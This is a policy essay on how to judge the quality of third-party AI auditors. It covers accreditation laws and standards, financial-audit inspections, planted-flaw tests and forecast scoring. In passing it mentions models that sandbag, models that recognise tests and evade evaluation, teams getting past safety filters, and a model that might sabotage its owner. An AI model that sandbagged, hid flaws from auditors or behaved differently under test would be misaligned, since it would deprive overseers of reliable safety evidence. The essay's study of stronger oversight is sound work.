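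The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. To find interesting failures, Anthropic tailored many of its test scenarios to the models it was working with. It warns that one model may fail less often than another partly because the researchers didn't find the scenario most likely to make that model fail. A developer could cite such a result as evidence that its model is safer than a rival's.

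Even an able auditor may therefore have little idea how many flaws it misses. Testers can plant flaws in a model and count how many the auditor finds, but the score applies only to the kinds of flaw and model tested. It can also go out of date when a new model recognises tests more easily.

None of these experiments compared commercial auditors with one another. Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools, Taylor and colleagues tested a single team, and Treutlein and colleagues tested one Anthropic employee on Anthropic's own models. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for analysis of the quality of auditors and their audits, and publish the results. A hospital chain choosing between two audit firms would need that analysis, because it can't learn from these experiments whether either firm would find 6% or 94% of a given kind of flaw.

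## What accreditation can and cannot screen for

A hospital chain that can't judge the quality of its auditors' work could look for accredited auditors and trust the accrediting body to have checked them. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, picks accreditation as the first infrastructure to build because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work". Brown adds that people who have never done an audit can have LinkedIn profiles that sound amazing.

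How much accreditation would help depends on whether an auditor that finds few flaws could still get it.

### The bodies above the auditor

Suppose a developer wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for the policies and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. A certifier audits the developer against that standard. A national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, checks that the certifier is competent and follows the rules for certifiers. The government that appointed the accreditation body oversees it, and accreditation bodies in different countries review one another. American financial auditing has a similar structure. Audit firms check companies' accounts against accounting standards, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the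 board.

Each body mostly examines the one below it. The accreditor sees the certifier's files and staff but seldom the AI system, so a dangerous flaw can go unnoticed even if everyone above the auditor does their job. Accreditors make sure "everyone is playing the game by the right rules", as Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom, but an auditor can follow every rule and still find very little.

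In *Going pro?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts. The interviewees broadly agreed that auditors need technical and legal knowledge and experience in managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should accredit them. Many wanted accreditation, but Groves and colleagues concluded that it is "not a silver bullet". The interviews suggest that an accreditor starting today would have no agreed definition of a good auditor, though 15 interviews can't establish whether accredited auditors find more flaws.

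### When a minimum standard repairs the market

Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, considered a market like Akerlof's in which the state bars sellers below a minimum quality. Average quality rises, so buyers will pay more, and good sellers who would have left can afford to stay.

In the worked example with five strong auditors and five weak ones, the strong auditors leave and the remaining audits produce a total gain of $0.5m. If a regulator could identify and ban the weak auditors, buyers would pay up to $1.6m for an audit, the strong auditors would stay, and the gain would be $3.0m. The gain would be $3.5m if buyers could tell the auditors apart, because a ban also removes the weak audits, which are worth slightly more than they cost.

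Leland found that a minimum standard is more likely to help when buyers care a lot about quality, when demand falls little as the price rises, when better quality is cheap to supply, and when poor quality is worth little. AI safety assurance seems to meet most of these conditions, at least when auditors are looking for dangerous flaws. It is less clear that better quality is cheap to supply, because that depends on what capable auditors could earn elsewhere.

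Leland also warned that a profession allowed to set its own standard may well set it too high, because its members gain when they have fewer competitors. If the strong auditors' professional body in the example demanded a qualification that only two of the five had, those two could charge close to $1.6m. Relying parties would lose three good audits, each worth $0.6m more than it costs.

An accreditor that makes mistakes can still keep strong auditors in the market if few weak ones apply. At the costs in the example, five strong auditors can survive alongside three weak ones, but a fourth weak auditor would bring the price below $1.0m and drive the strong ones out. With five weak applicants, the accreditor needs to reject only two. But an accredited weak auditor would earn about $0.9m or more per audit, so many more would apply. If 50 applied, the accreditor would have to reject 47.

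### Why a credential must cost weak auditors more

A regulator in Leland's model can enforce a minimum quality, but an accreditor usually sees only what applicants choose to present. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when a credential can separate good applicants from bad ones even if earning it teaches them nothing.

In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones only *y*/2, perhaps because they find it easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. Qualifying raises anyone's pay by 1, so the less productive workers won't bother if *y*\* is above 1, and the more productive ones will qualify as long as *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. No requirement would separate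 them if education cost both groups the same.

Auditors are harder to separate than Spence's workers because weak auditors gain more from the credential than strong ones do. Suppose that in the worked example, accredited auditors can charge $1.6m per audit and others only $0.2m. A strong auditor spends $1.0m on each audit and wouldn't sell any without accreditation, so it gains $0.6m per audit from being accredited. A weak auditor spends $0.1m either way, so it gains $1.4m. To attract only strong auditors, the requirements would have to cost them less than $0.6m per audit and cost weak auditors more than $1.4m, or at least 2.3 times as much. If a strong audit cost only $0.5m, the minimum ratio would fall to about 1.3.

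Fees, forms and policy manuals cost strong and weak auditors about the same, so requiring them can't screen out the weak ones. An exam costs weak auditors more because they fail it more often, but it deters them only if they expect to spend more on passing than accreditation is worth to them. If each attempt costs $100,000, and strong auditors pass 80% of the time and weak ones 10%, a strong auditor can expect to spend $125,000 on passing and a weak one $1m. Passing is worth $14m a year to a weak auditor that does ten audits a year, so it will keep trying unless the accreditor limits the number of attempts.

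### What the existing requirements check

#### ISO/IEC 42006

In July 2025, the International Organization for Standardization published requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). According to its partner for electrical and electronic standards, the IEC (2025), these requirements add to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and support "competence, consistency and reliability". BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) notes that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because the market is new.

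Competence criteria could be harder for weak certifiers to meet than for strong ones, if accreditors examine staff seriously. But the criteria require competence at auditing management systems, which is mainly verification, so an excellent certifier might employ nobody who can get past a developer's virus filter.

#### California's register of auditors

California enacted *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) on 9 September 2026. The law requires a state agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law.

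To register, an auditor supplies its name and contact details, the laws it audits under, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must describe the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of the auditor's methods. This is the law's closest requirement to one on an auditor's ability to detect problems, but it applies only to auditors that make such claims. They may redact trade secrets, and the law doesn't require the agency to check the rest.

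The law also requires each audit team to collectively have the necessary knowledge and skills, but no one tests this in advance. The agency may investigate after a complaint, and can remove an auditor from the register once the auditor has had a chance to fix or contest the problem. This process may work against an auditor that skipped half its tests if an employee reports it, and the law protects employees who do. It works poorly against an honest auditor that misses flaws, because nobody knows there is anything to complain about.

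The independence rules are more specific. Auditors may not have financial or business ties likely to impair their judgment, though they may accept a reasonable audit fee. They also may not audit their own work, negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit, or assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit at that developer in the previous 12 months.

Rules like the last two could burden strong auditors more than weak ones, the reverse of what Spence's condition requires. Developers are more eager to hire the best auditors, and people who have just left a developer may know best where its problems are. An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped auditors from working for a developer for 12 months after auditing it. Dropping that rule makes auditing more attractive to people with other good job options, but leaves them a reason to please a developer that might later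 hire them.

Licensed accountants who follow their professional standards automatically satisfy the law's rules on independence and competence. Those standards require competence, but accountancy exams don't test whether someone can get a chatbot to produce outputs it shouldn't.

#### California's designated verifiers

The governor signed a companion law on the same day (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It creates a voluntary status, "independent verification organization", for auditors with "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of AI systems. The same agency must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028. It must consider whether applicants can assess risks, have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and remain independent of the companies they assess. Applicants must also submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use.

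SB 813 leaves more room than AB 1405 for a real test of ability. The agency could judge an auditor's expertise by whether it finds flaws that testers have planted in a model. Or it could accept staff CVs and a description of methods, which a weak auditor could easily provide.

The law requires the agency to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The professionals in Leland's model want a high standard to keep rivals out, but developers who buy the audits may prefer a low one. Both groups may be consulted, and their interests won't necessarily cancel out. They could settle on requirements that are expensive for small auditors to document and easy for large ones to meet.

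According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of the law would have created a commission to publish both minimum standards for AI systems and advanced standards reflecting emerging best practice. A developer wanting to prove that its system exceeded the minimum would have had a reason to hire a more capable auditor. The enacted law does not create this commission or require developers to hire a designated verifier.

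The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the two California laws as creating standards and a state licensing process. So far, neither law guarantees that the state has tested auditors' ability, though "licensing" suggests it has. Both laws also come late, because the companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, a year before California's criteria are due and two years before its register opens.

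#### Virginia's study of licensing

Virginia is further behind and has ordered only a study. A February draft of Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) would have added rules for independent verification organisations to the state code. The act that the governor approved in April, published in Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), instead requires a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for such organisations is feasible and, if it recommends one, whether the state could license them. The commission's report was due by 1 November 2026, and the General Assembly budgeted $25,000 for the work.

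The commission's remit includes considering whether "identifiable and measurable metrics" exist for the level of risk. A licence based on tests of auditors' ability would need similar metrics for their detection rates.

#### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. They include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation organisations, who would benefit from better working conditions.

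Under the letter's independence condition, AI companies may not own or govern their evaluators. The evaluators must keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. These rules exclude auditors with conflicts of interest, including some very able ones, but a new and incompetent firm with no other clients would meet them easily.

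Other conditions help strong auditors do better work. Evaluators would get the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, and protection from retaliation if they reach unflattering conclusions. Access is more useful to an auditor who knows what to look for, so these conditions may widen the gap in quality between strong and weak auditors' work without helping anyone tell the auditors apart.

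Under the heading of differing viewpoints, the letter says companies should embed several organisations and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ. This is the condition most likely to expose weak auditors. If two auditors with the same access examine the same model and only one finds a serious flaw, relying parties learn something about both. A weak auditor has more to lose from that comparison than a strong one, as Spence's condition requires. The letter also calls for deep technical expertise, but doesn't say how to establish whether an auditor has it.

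#### The proposed federal clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and help to fund them and assign their work. Accreditation would involve "clear minimum benchmarks and standards". A benchmark could be a minimum detection rate or a minimum number of qualified staff, but only a minimum detection rate would directly exclude auditors that miss too many problems.

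The proposal also raises the question of who controls the accreditor. It warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and that partisan influence on them will probably grow. Even an accreditor with good tests might avoid failing a well-connected auditor if it fears a change of government.

| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | What it would check | Does it test detection? |
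|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Published July 2025 | Procedure, independence and competence in auditing management systems | Not for flaws in models |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registration required from 2029 | Registration, with procedure and independence mostly left to complaints | No |
| California SB 813 | Enacted; criteria due by 2028 | Expertise, methods and independence | Undecided |
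| Virginia HB 797 | Study ordered | Nothing yet | No |
| Evaluator Forum letter | Voluntary | Independence, access and openness | Indirectly, if several evaluators examine the same model |
| Federal clearinghouse | Proposal | Minimum benchmarks and standards for auditors | Depends on the benchmarks |

### What inspections did for financial auditing

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after Enron's collapse. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the board. It also inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year, and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's past audits and read the working papers to check whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion.

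DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients each left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). The firms that left were worse on average than those that stayed, judging by peer reviews, inspection reports and whether they had avoided inspection. Their former clients were then more likely to receive a going-concern opinion, a warning that the company may not survive the next year.

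This is the opposite of adverse selection, and Spence's condition explains why it could happen. Inspection demands less of a careful firm, which only has to open its files, than of a careless one, which has to start doing work it used to skip. But the 2002 law also changed many other things, and some small firms may have left because they couldn't spread the new costs over enough clients. Using inspection reports to measure quality also partly assumes the inspectors were right.

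Foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States are also subject to PCAOB inspection, but some governments refused to let the inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors in those countries with auditors in countries that allowed inspections. Auditors in countries that allowed inspections issued going-concern opinions and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often, and their clients seemed to manipulate earnings less. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began, which makes it more likely that the inspections caused the differences.

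Investors and clients seem to have noticed the new regime. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) compared companies whose audits came under the regime at different times, and found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news once it applied. *Regulatory oversight and auditor market share* (Aobdia and Shroff, 2017) found that foreign auditors gained about 4% to 6% in market share after the board published its inspection reports on them.

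It is less clear that the reports helped buyers tell one American auditor from another. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found in *Auditing the auditors* that clients did not treat the inspection reports as a useful signal of quality. Before 2002, accounting firms reviewed one another and published an overall opinion. The board gives no overall grade, and by law it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Inspections may therefore have raised the average quality of audits while leaving the public with less information about which firms were best.

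Inspectors also judge the auditor's evidence rather than whether the accounts were right. The board reported that 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. Yet material restatements by American public companies are at a historic low, according to Doxey and colleagues. Inspectors choose riskier audits, which explains some of the difference, but an auditor can also reach the right conclusion with too little evidence.

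Auditors may also cheat. KPMG, one of the Big Four, hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine, and its staff then revised some of the working papers. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50m for this and employees' cheating on internal training exams. In 2022 it fined EY, another Big Four firm, $100m after staff cheated on the ethics exams that accountants need for their licences. An accreditor for AI auditors should expect similar cheating, especially if it reuses its tests.

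### Whether inspections would work for AI auditors

Accreditors could easily copy one part of the PCAOB's method by having inspectors check whether an AI auditor ran the tests it reported, read the logs it claimed to have read and followed up on suspicious results. These checks could detect moral hazard, where an able auditor shirks. The auditors in the sandbagging game would presumably have passed such an inspection, even though they misjudged four of the five models.

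To measure an auditor's ability, inspectors would have to re-examine some of the AI systems it audited. Suppose they re-examine ten systems that an auditor in the worked example gave clean reports, and have an 80% chance of finding each flaw the auditor missed. They would find at least one missed flaw about 53% of the time if the auditor is weak, and about 16% of the time if it is strong. That is useful evidence, but if each re-examination costs as much as a strong audit, inspecting a single auditor would cost about $10m. The inspectors would also do worse if the missed flaws were unusually hard to find.

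If inspectors found only 10% of flaws, they would catch a weak auditor missing a flaw about 9% of the time, and nearly every auditor would pass. An accreditor therefore has to compete with auditors and developers for the same small group of experts, or find a cheaper way to test applicants. Financial audits are easier to inspect because inspectors can recalculate the figures from records that don't change, whereas the model behind an old AI audit may no longer be available.

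### The case against accreditation

Accreditation could push out small research groups and leave the market to large compliance firms, though fees alone are unlikely to drive out good groups. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports an official estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5m to $10m a year to run. If 100 auditors split the lower figure equally, each would pay $50,000 a year, which is $250 per audit for a firm doing 200 audits and $12,500 per audit for a research group doing four. Even $12,500 is small beside the $1.0m cost of a strong audit in the example. The time a small group's few experts spend on documentation may matter more.

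Small outsiders sometimes find what established testers miss. Raji and colleagues give the example of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, which regularly tested facial recognition systems but for years didn't measure whether they worked equally well for different groups. After the Gender Shades audit by the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, NIST found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. An accreditor that judged testers by their resources and documented procedures would probably have ranked NIST far above its critics.

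Legislators can limit this problem by requiring accreditation only for some work. California's register covers audits related to compliance with state law, so a research group that tests a public chatbot and publishes the result apparently wouldn't need to register. SB 813 explicitly lets universities and nonprofits apply for designation. But developers may prefer registered auditors even for work that doesn't require registration, which would put pressure on other auditors to register.

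Another objection is that accreditation preserves old methods. Some practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed felt that standards constrain both the process of assurance and its outcomes. This is a serious problem when models learn to recognise tests that worked on their predecessors. International standards typically come up for review every five years, and an auditor could keep its accreditation between reviews by running tests that no longer detect problems.

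To avoid this problem, standards could describe what an audit must achieve and leave the choice of tests to the auditor, as Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, suggested to Fathom. Groves and colleagues recommend separate qualifications for different specialisms, which accreditors could update one at a time. California's agency must also regularly review its criteria for verifiers. However, flexible standards require accreditors to judge whether unfamiliar methods work, which takes more expertise than applying a checklist.

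The objection most relevant to adverse selection is that accreditation gives weak auditors a seal. From 2029, registered auditors in California must display their registration number in every advertisement for covered audits. The agency's website must state prominently that registration isn't an endorsement, but the advertisements don't have to. In the worked example, a hospital chain that took the number as proof of a strong audit would pay up to $1.6m for a weak one worth $0.2m. Some website visitors probably made the same mistake with TRUSTe's privacy seals.

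Accreditors could reduce the confusion by stating exactly what they checked. Under the current rules, an accurate label for most auditors would be "Registered; ability to find flaws not tested", though few would use it voluntarily. Desai, whose firm sells accredited assurance, describes accreditation as a way to verify competence and impartiality, alongside disclosure of methods and independent review of the work.

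Even a register that lists auditors without testing them could eventually help buyers. California's law requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. When a system causes harm, investigators will be able to look up who audited it and what the auditor reported, including any warnings about the problem.

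## How to build a track record for AI auditors

Reputation might separate good auditors from bad ones without accreditors, because an auditor whose clean reports keep proving wrong should lose clients. AI assurance already relies heavily on reputation. According to Fathom, a Fortune 100 company that wants an AI system evaluated calls one of a handful of recognised names.

Customers have trouble judging auditors because they mostly see a small and delayed sample of the auditors' failures. When an auditor catches a flaw, the developer fixes it, nobody is harmed and the public may never hear about it. Flaws that the auditor misses may stay hidden for years.

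### How many audits a reputation takes

Suppose that in the worked example, half of the missed flaws eventually come to light.

| Per 1,000 audits | Strong auditor | Weak auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with a serious flaw | 100 | 100 |
| Flaws found | 80 | 10 |
| Flaws missed | 20 | 90 |
| Missed flaws that later surface | 10 | 45 |
| Share of all audits that events contradict | 1% | 4.5% |

A customer who sees only these contradictions has to work out whether an auditor's rate is 1% or 4.5%. The standard formula for the number of audits needed is

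*n* = [(1.645√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 1.282√(*r*(1 − *r*))) / (*p* − *r*)]²

Using 1.645 limits the chance of misjudging an auditor whose true rate is *p* to 5%. Using 1.282 gives a 90% chance (the "power" of the test) of correctly judging one whose true rate is *r*. If the customer most wants to avoid rejecting strong auditors, *p* is 1% and *r* is 4.5%, and the answer is (0.429/0.035)², or about 150 audits. If the customer most wants to avoid accepting weak ones, *p* is 4.5% and *r* is 1%, and the answer is (0.469/0.035)², or about 180 audits.

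For example, a customer could trust any auditor that had no more than three reports contradicted in 170 audits. A weak auditor would pass this test 5% of the time and a strong one 91%. But an auditor that does ten audits a year would need 17 years to build this record, and one that audited all six signers of the White House accord every year would need 28. By then its staff, its methods and the models it audits would all have changed.

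Customers don't have to wait for that much certainty. Metrick, Baks and Wachter found that an investor should put some money with active fund managers even if they believe only one manager in 10,000 has skill. Ordinary statistical tests can't distinguish that belief from the belief that none do. A hospital chain can likewise act on incomplete evidence. If it first thinks an auditor is equally likely to be strong or weak, 50 audits without a contradiction should raise its estimate that the auditor is strong to 86%.

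That estimate assumes the hospital can't see what the reports said. If it learns that all 50 were clean, its estimate should fall to 13%, since a long run of clean reports suggests that the auditor is weak.

Publishing confirmed findings would therefore help a lot. A strong auditor finds a flaw in 8% of its audits and a weak one in 1%, so by the same formula a customer could tell them apart after 53 to 67 audits. At ten audits a year, that would still take more than five years.

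An auditor's record also depends on its clients. Suppose that 30% of the strong auditor's clients have flawed systems, perhaps because worried developers seek it out, while only 5% of the weak auditor's clients do. Later events would then contradict 3% of the strong auditor's audits and 2.25% of the weak auditor's. Customers who compared only these rates would choose the weak auditor, and waiting for more data would not correct the mistake.

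### Testing auditors with planted flaws

An accreditor could turn auditing games into an exam for auditors, or planted-flaw test. Each test has something to find, and the tester knows the right answer at once. With three tests and a pass mark of two, an auditor with detection rate *d* passes with probability

3*d*²(1 − *d*) + *d*³

The weak auditor's chance of passing at least two of the three tests is 3 × 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.001, or 2.8%. The strong auditor's chance is 3 × 0.64 × 0.2 + 0.512, or 89.6%. Three tests can therefore separate the two about as well as 170 ordinary audits.

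This test is accurate enough to protect the market in the worked example, even if the high price of accredited audits attracts many weak applicants. If 50 weak auditors and five strong ones took the test, about 1.4 of the weak and 4.5 of the strong would pass on average. Strong auditors would then be about 76% of those accredited, well above the 57% needed to keep them in the market.

The test is less reliable at telling auditors apart when their detection rates are closer. If the rates were 58% and 35%, the stronger auditor would pass 62% of the time and the weaker one 28%. The tester would need about 38 planted flaws to separate them with the reliability used in the formula above. Losing the better auditor does less harm when the two are this similar, so an accreditor might reasonably settle for fewer planted flaws.

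#### Who plants the flaws

Developers know their models best, so they could plant the flaws used to test auditors, but a developer that wants a lenient auditor could tell its favourite what to look for. Rival auditors have the skill to plant flaws, but they also have a motive to make the test impossible. A government institute could do the job, as the UK AI Security Institute did in the sandbagging game. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". Its standards would need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. That body would be well placed to run planted-flaw tests if it could hire people able to make them.

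Laboratories already have a similar system called proficiency testing, in which a provider sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their results against criteria set in advance. The international standard for these providers is ISO/IEC 17043. Its final draft, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2023), makes providers responsible for resisting commercial and financial pressure. They may take outside advice, but they may not let anyone else design the scheme, mark the results or approve the reports. An accreditor of AI auditors that followed this rule couldn't let AI developers write its tests.

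The draft also requires providers to guard against collusion between participants and to set a policy on when to disclose the answers, so that nobody gains from learning them early. Tests of AI auditors would need both, because one message could reveal a planted flaw. The provider must also check that its samples are alike and don't change during the round. For AI, that means giving every auditor the same frozen version of the model and confirming beforehand that the planted behaviour still appears. *Publication of ISO/IEC 17043:2023* (2023), from ILAC, the international association of laboratory accreditors, gave providers until 31 May 2026 to switch to the new edition, so these rules are now in general use.

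#### Hiding the test

ISO tells proficiency test providers to instruct laboratories to treat test samples like routine ones, but laboratories don't always comply. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that analyse a test sample several times and report the average, although they analyse an ordinary sample once. Anecdotal evidence suggests that some also stop other work and recalibrate their instruments when a test sample arrives. An AI auditor that knew it was being tested could give its three best people a month to work on the test, then send junior staff to its paying clients.

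The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police, tries to prevent this by hiding tests among real cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center set up these tests in six laboratory sections, in addition to the yearly open tests that accreditation requires. Staff from a separate quality division prepare the test cases and copy the usual packaging and paperwork.

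*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl et al., 2022) reports results for examiners who judge whether the same gun fired two bullets or cartridge cases. The quality division fired guns, including some that the police were about to destroy, and marked the evidence with ultraviolet ink that the examiners couldn't see. It aimed to make about 5% of the section's cases fake. In 51 fake cases over five and a half years, the examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a true match.

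However, the examiners answered "inconclusive" in 225 of 558 determinations. When the items came from different guns, they did so 74% of the time. The laboratory counts these answers as satisfactory, since some of the evidence was deliberately poor and the profession's standards allow them. But a spotless record means less if examiners can decline the hard questions. An AI auditor could likewise protect its record by writing "further testing needed" whenever it was unsure. When measuring the auditor's detection rate, the tester should count that answer as a miss if the flaw is present.

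Hidden tests are harder to arrange in AI, because an auditor knows who its client is. But a developer that gives an auditor several versions of a model could include one with a planted flaw. Only the testing body and a few of the developer's staff would know which one. Houston has to keep its fake evidence out of the national ballistics database, and an AI tester would have to reveal the test before the auditor warned the public. The planted flaw should also be harmless if it leaks. For example, the model could give away the recipe for an invented chemical instead of a real nerve agent.

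Hidden tests alone would take too long. If 5% of audits were tests, an auditor with ten audits a year would take six years to complete three tests. It makes more sense to require an open test before accreditation, to measure what an auditor can do at its best, and hidden tests afterwards, to check whether it does the same for clients.

#### Including sound systems

The tester should include some systems with nothing planted, without telling auditors how many, to count false alarms as well as finds. It should give credit only to auditors who identify the planted behaviour and can reproduce it.

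Three tests with a pass mark of two are too few to measure an auditor's false-alarm rate. An auditor that raised no false alarms on three sound systems could still have a true rate as high as 63%, because an auditor with that rate would raise none on three systems about 5% of the time (0.37³). If it raised none on 30 sound systems, the upper limit would fall to about 10%. A cheap way to reach 30 tests is to count each warning in ordinary audits as a test and have a second team try to reproduce it.

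A system that the tester considers sound may also have a real flaw. Someone has to investigate each apparent false alarm before marking it wrong, or the test will penalise the auditors who find the most flaws.

#### Using fresh flaws that resemble real ones

Testers should plant new flaws in each round, because auditors will study the old ones. Moderately difficult flaws will best distinguish skilled auditors from weak ones. Testers should also vary the type of flaw and publish a score for each type, so that a buyer such as a hospital can see how auditors perform on the dangers it cares about.

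The most serious doubt about these tests is whether planted flaws resemble natural ones. The automated auditors' success in AuditBench depended heavily on how researchers had trained the models. An auditor might learn to recognise traces of deliberate training and still miss flaws that arise by accident.

Testers could check planted-flaw tests against real flaws that the public doesn't know about yet. When a developer discovers a serious flaw in an unreleased model, it could save a copy of the model before fixing the flaw and let several auditors examine the copy. If the auditors who do best on these flaws also do best on planted ones, the planted tests are probably a fair substitute. But this method covers only flaws that someone has already found, and no test can measure how often auditors miss flaws that nobody knows how to detect.

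### Scoring auditors' forecasts

Planted flaws test auditors only on problems the tester thought of. Auditors can also build a record on real systems by attaching probabilities to claims that someone will later check. For example, an auditor could write on 1 March that a named second team, with two weeks' access to the version of a filter the auditor tested, has a 20% chance of getting past it by 30 June, instead of writing that the filter "appears robust".

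The forecast has to specify the version, the deadline and who decides the outcome. Otherwise the developer may fix the filter in April, and nobody will know whether the forecast was right. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they remain valid, and an auditor could attach the same conditions to its forecasts.

A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a penalty. The rule is proper if forecasters get their lowest expected penalty by stating what they really believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the Brier score as an example:

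(*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the second team gets past the filter, the auditor who said 20% scores (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64. If the team fails, the auditor scores (0.2 − 0)², or 0.04.

Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* but states *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where lower is better. The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. An auditor who believes the probability is 20% but says 5% to please the developer therefore has an expected score 0.0225 worse than if they had said 20%.

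Waghmare and Ziegel compare two forecasters by averaging each one's scores over the same events and preferring the one with the lower average. The worked example assumes that a later investigation settles whether each system had a flaw, and that each auditor honestly reports how probable it thinks a flaw is after the audit.

| Forecaster | After finding a flaw | After finding none | Average Brier score |
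|---|---|---|---|
| Strong auditor | 100% | 2.2% | 0.020 |
| Weak auditor | 100% | 9.1% | 0.082 |
| Someone who examines nothing | Not applicable | 10% | 0.090 |

The strong auditor stands out clearly, while the weak one does hardly better than a person who has never seen the systems.

These averages mean little unless the auditors forecast the same events. An auditor with no skill would score 0.0099, twice as good as the strong auditor, by forecasting only events that happen 1% of the time and saying 1% every time. The testing body should therefore choose the claims, or at least require every auditor to forecast a common set.

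The choice of scoring rule also matters, because proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. This could affect how forecasters of disasters are ranked. If a disaster happens, the Brier score penalises a forecast of 0.1% only slightly more than one of 2% (0.998 against 0.960). The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the penalties are 6.9 and 3.9. It suits rare dangers better, but a single forecast of 0% for an event that then happens makes the forecaster's average penalty infinite, and no later forecast can repair it. The testing body should choose its rule before anyone makes a forecast.

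An auditor can make dozens of such forecasts in a single audit, so this kind of record grows much faster than a count of disasters. But the claims people can check within months may not be the ones that matter most. An auditor could be excellent at predicting whether a filter will hold for two weeks and still be unable to predict whether the model would sabotage its owner.

### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

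A simpler test would be to check only whether an auditor is calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often things happen. For example, events they call 30% likely should happen about 30% of the time. But people who know nothing can pass this test.

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) describe a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The first forecaster's Brier score is 0 and the second's is 0.25.

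The Brier score distinguishes these forecasters because it is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score measures how far each stated probability is from how often the events given that probability happened. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among events given the same forecast, so it is low only when the forecaster can sort events that will happen from events that won't. All three forecasters in the table above are calibrated, so their Brier scores differ only in refinement. Foster and Hart conclude that tests of expertise should use the Brier score instead of calibration alone.

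To be calibrated, the person in the table who examines nothing still has to know that 10% of systems are flawed. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of events without knowing even that, by choosing forecasts partly at random. The randomness is essential because any fixed method does badly on some sequence.

Pomatto's *Calibration and Approachability* sets out a simple version. The forecaster says only "25%" or "75%", and passes if events happen no more than half the time after "25%" and at least half the time after "75%". The forecaster tracks each forecast's error, meaning how far it is from passing. If either forecast has no error so far, the forecaster uses it; otherwise the forecaster picks at random, favoring the one with the smaller error. The forecaster sets the odds so that the expected effects on the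 two errors offset each other whether or not the event happens, and in the long run both errors shrink towards zero.

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) showed that the problem isn't limited to calibration. If a test reaches a verdict in a finite time and almost never fails a person who states the true probabilities, someone who doesn't know them can pass it almost as reliably, whatever happens.

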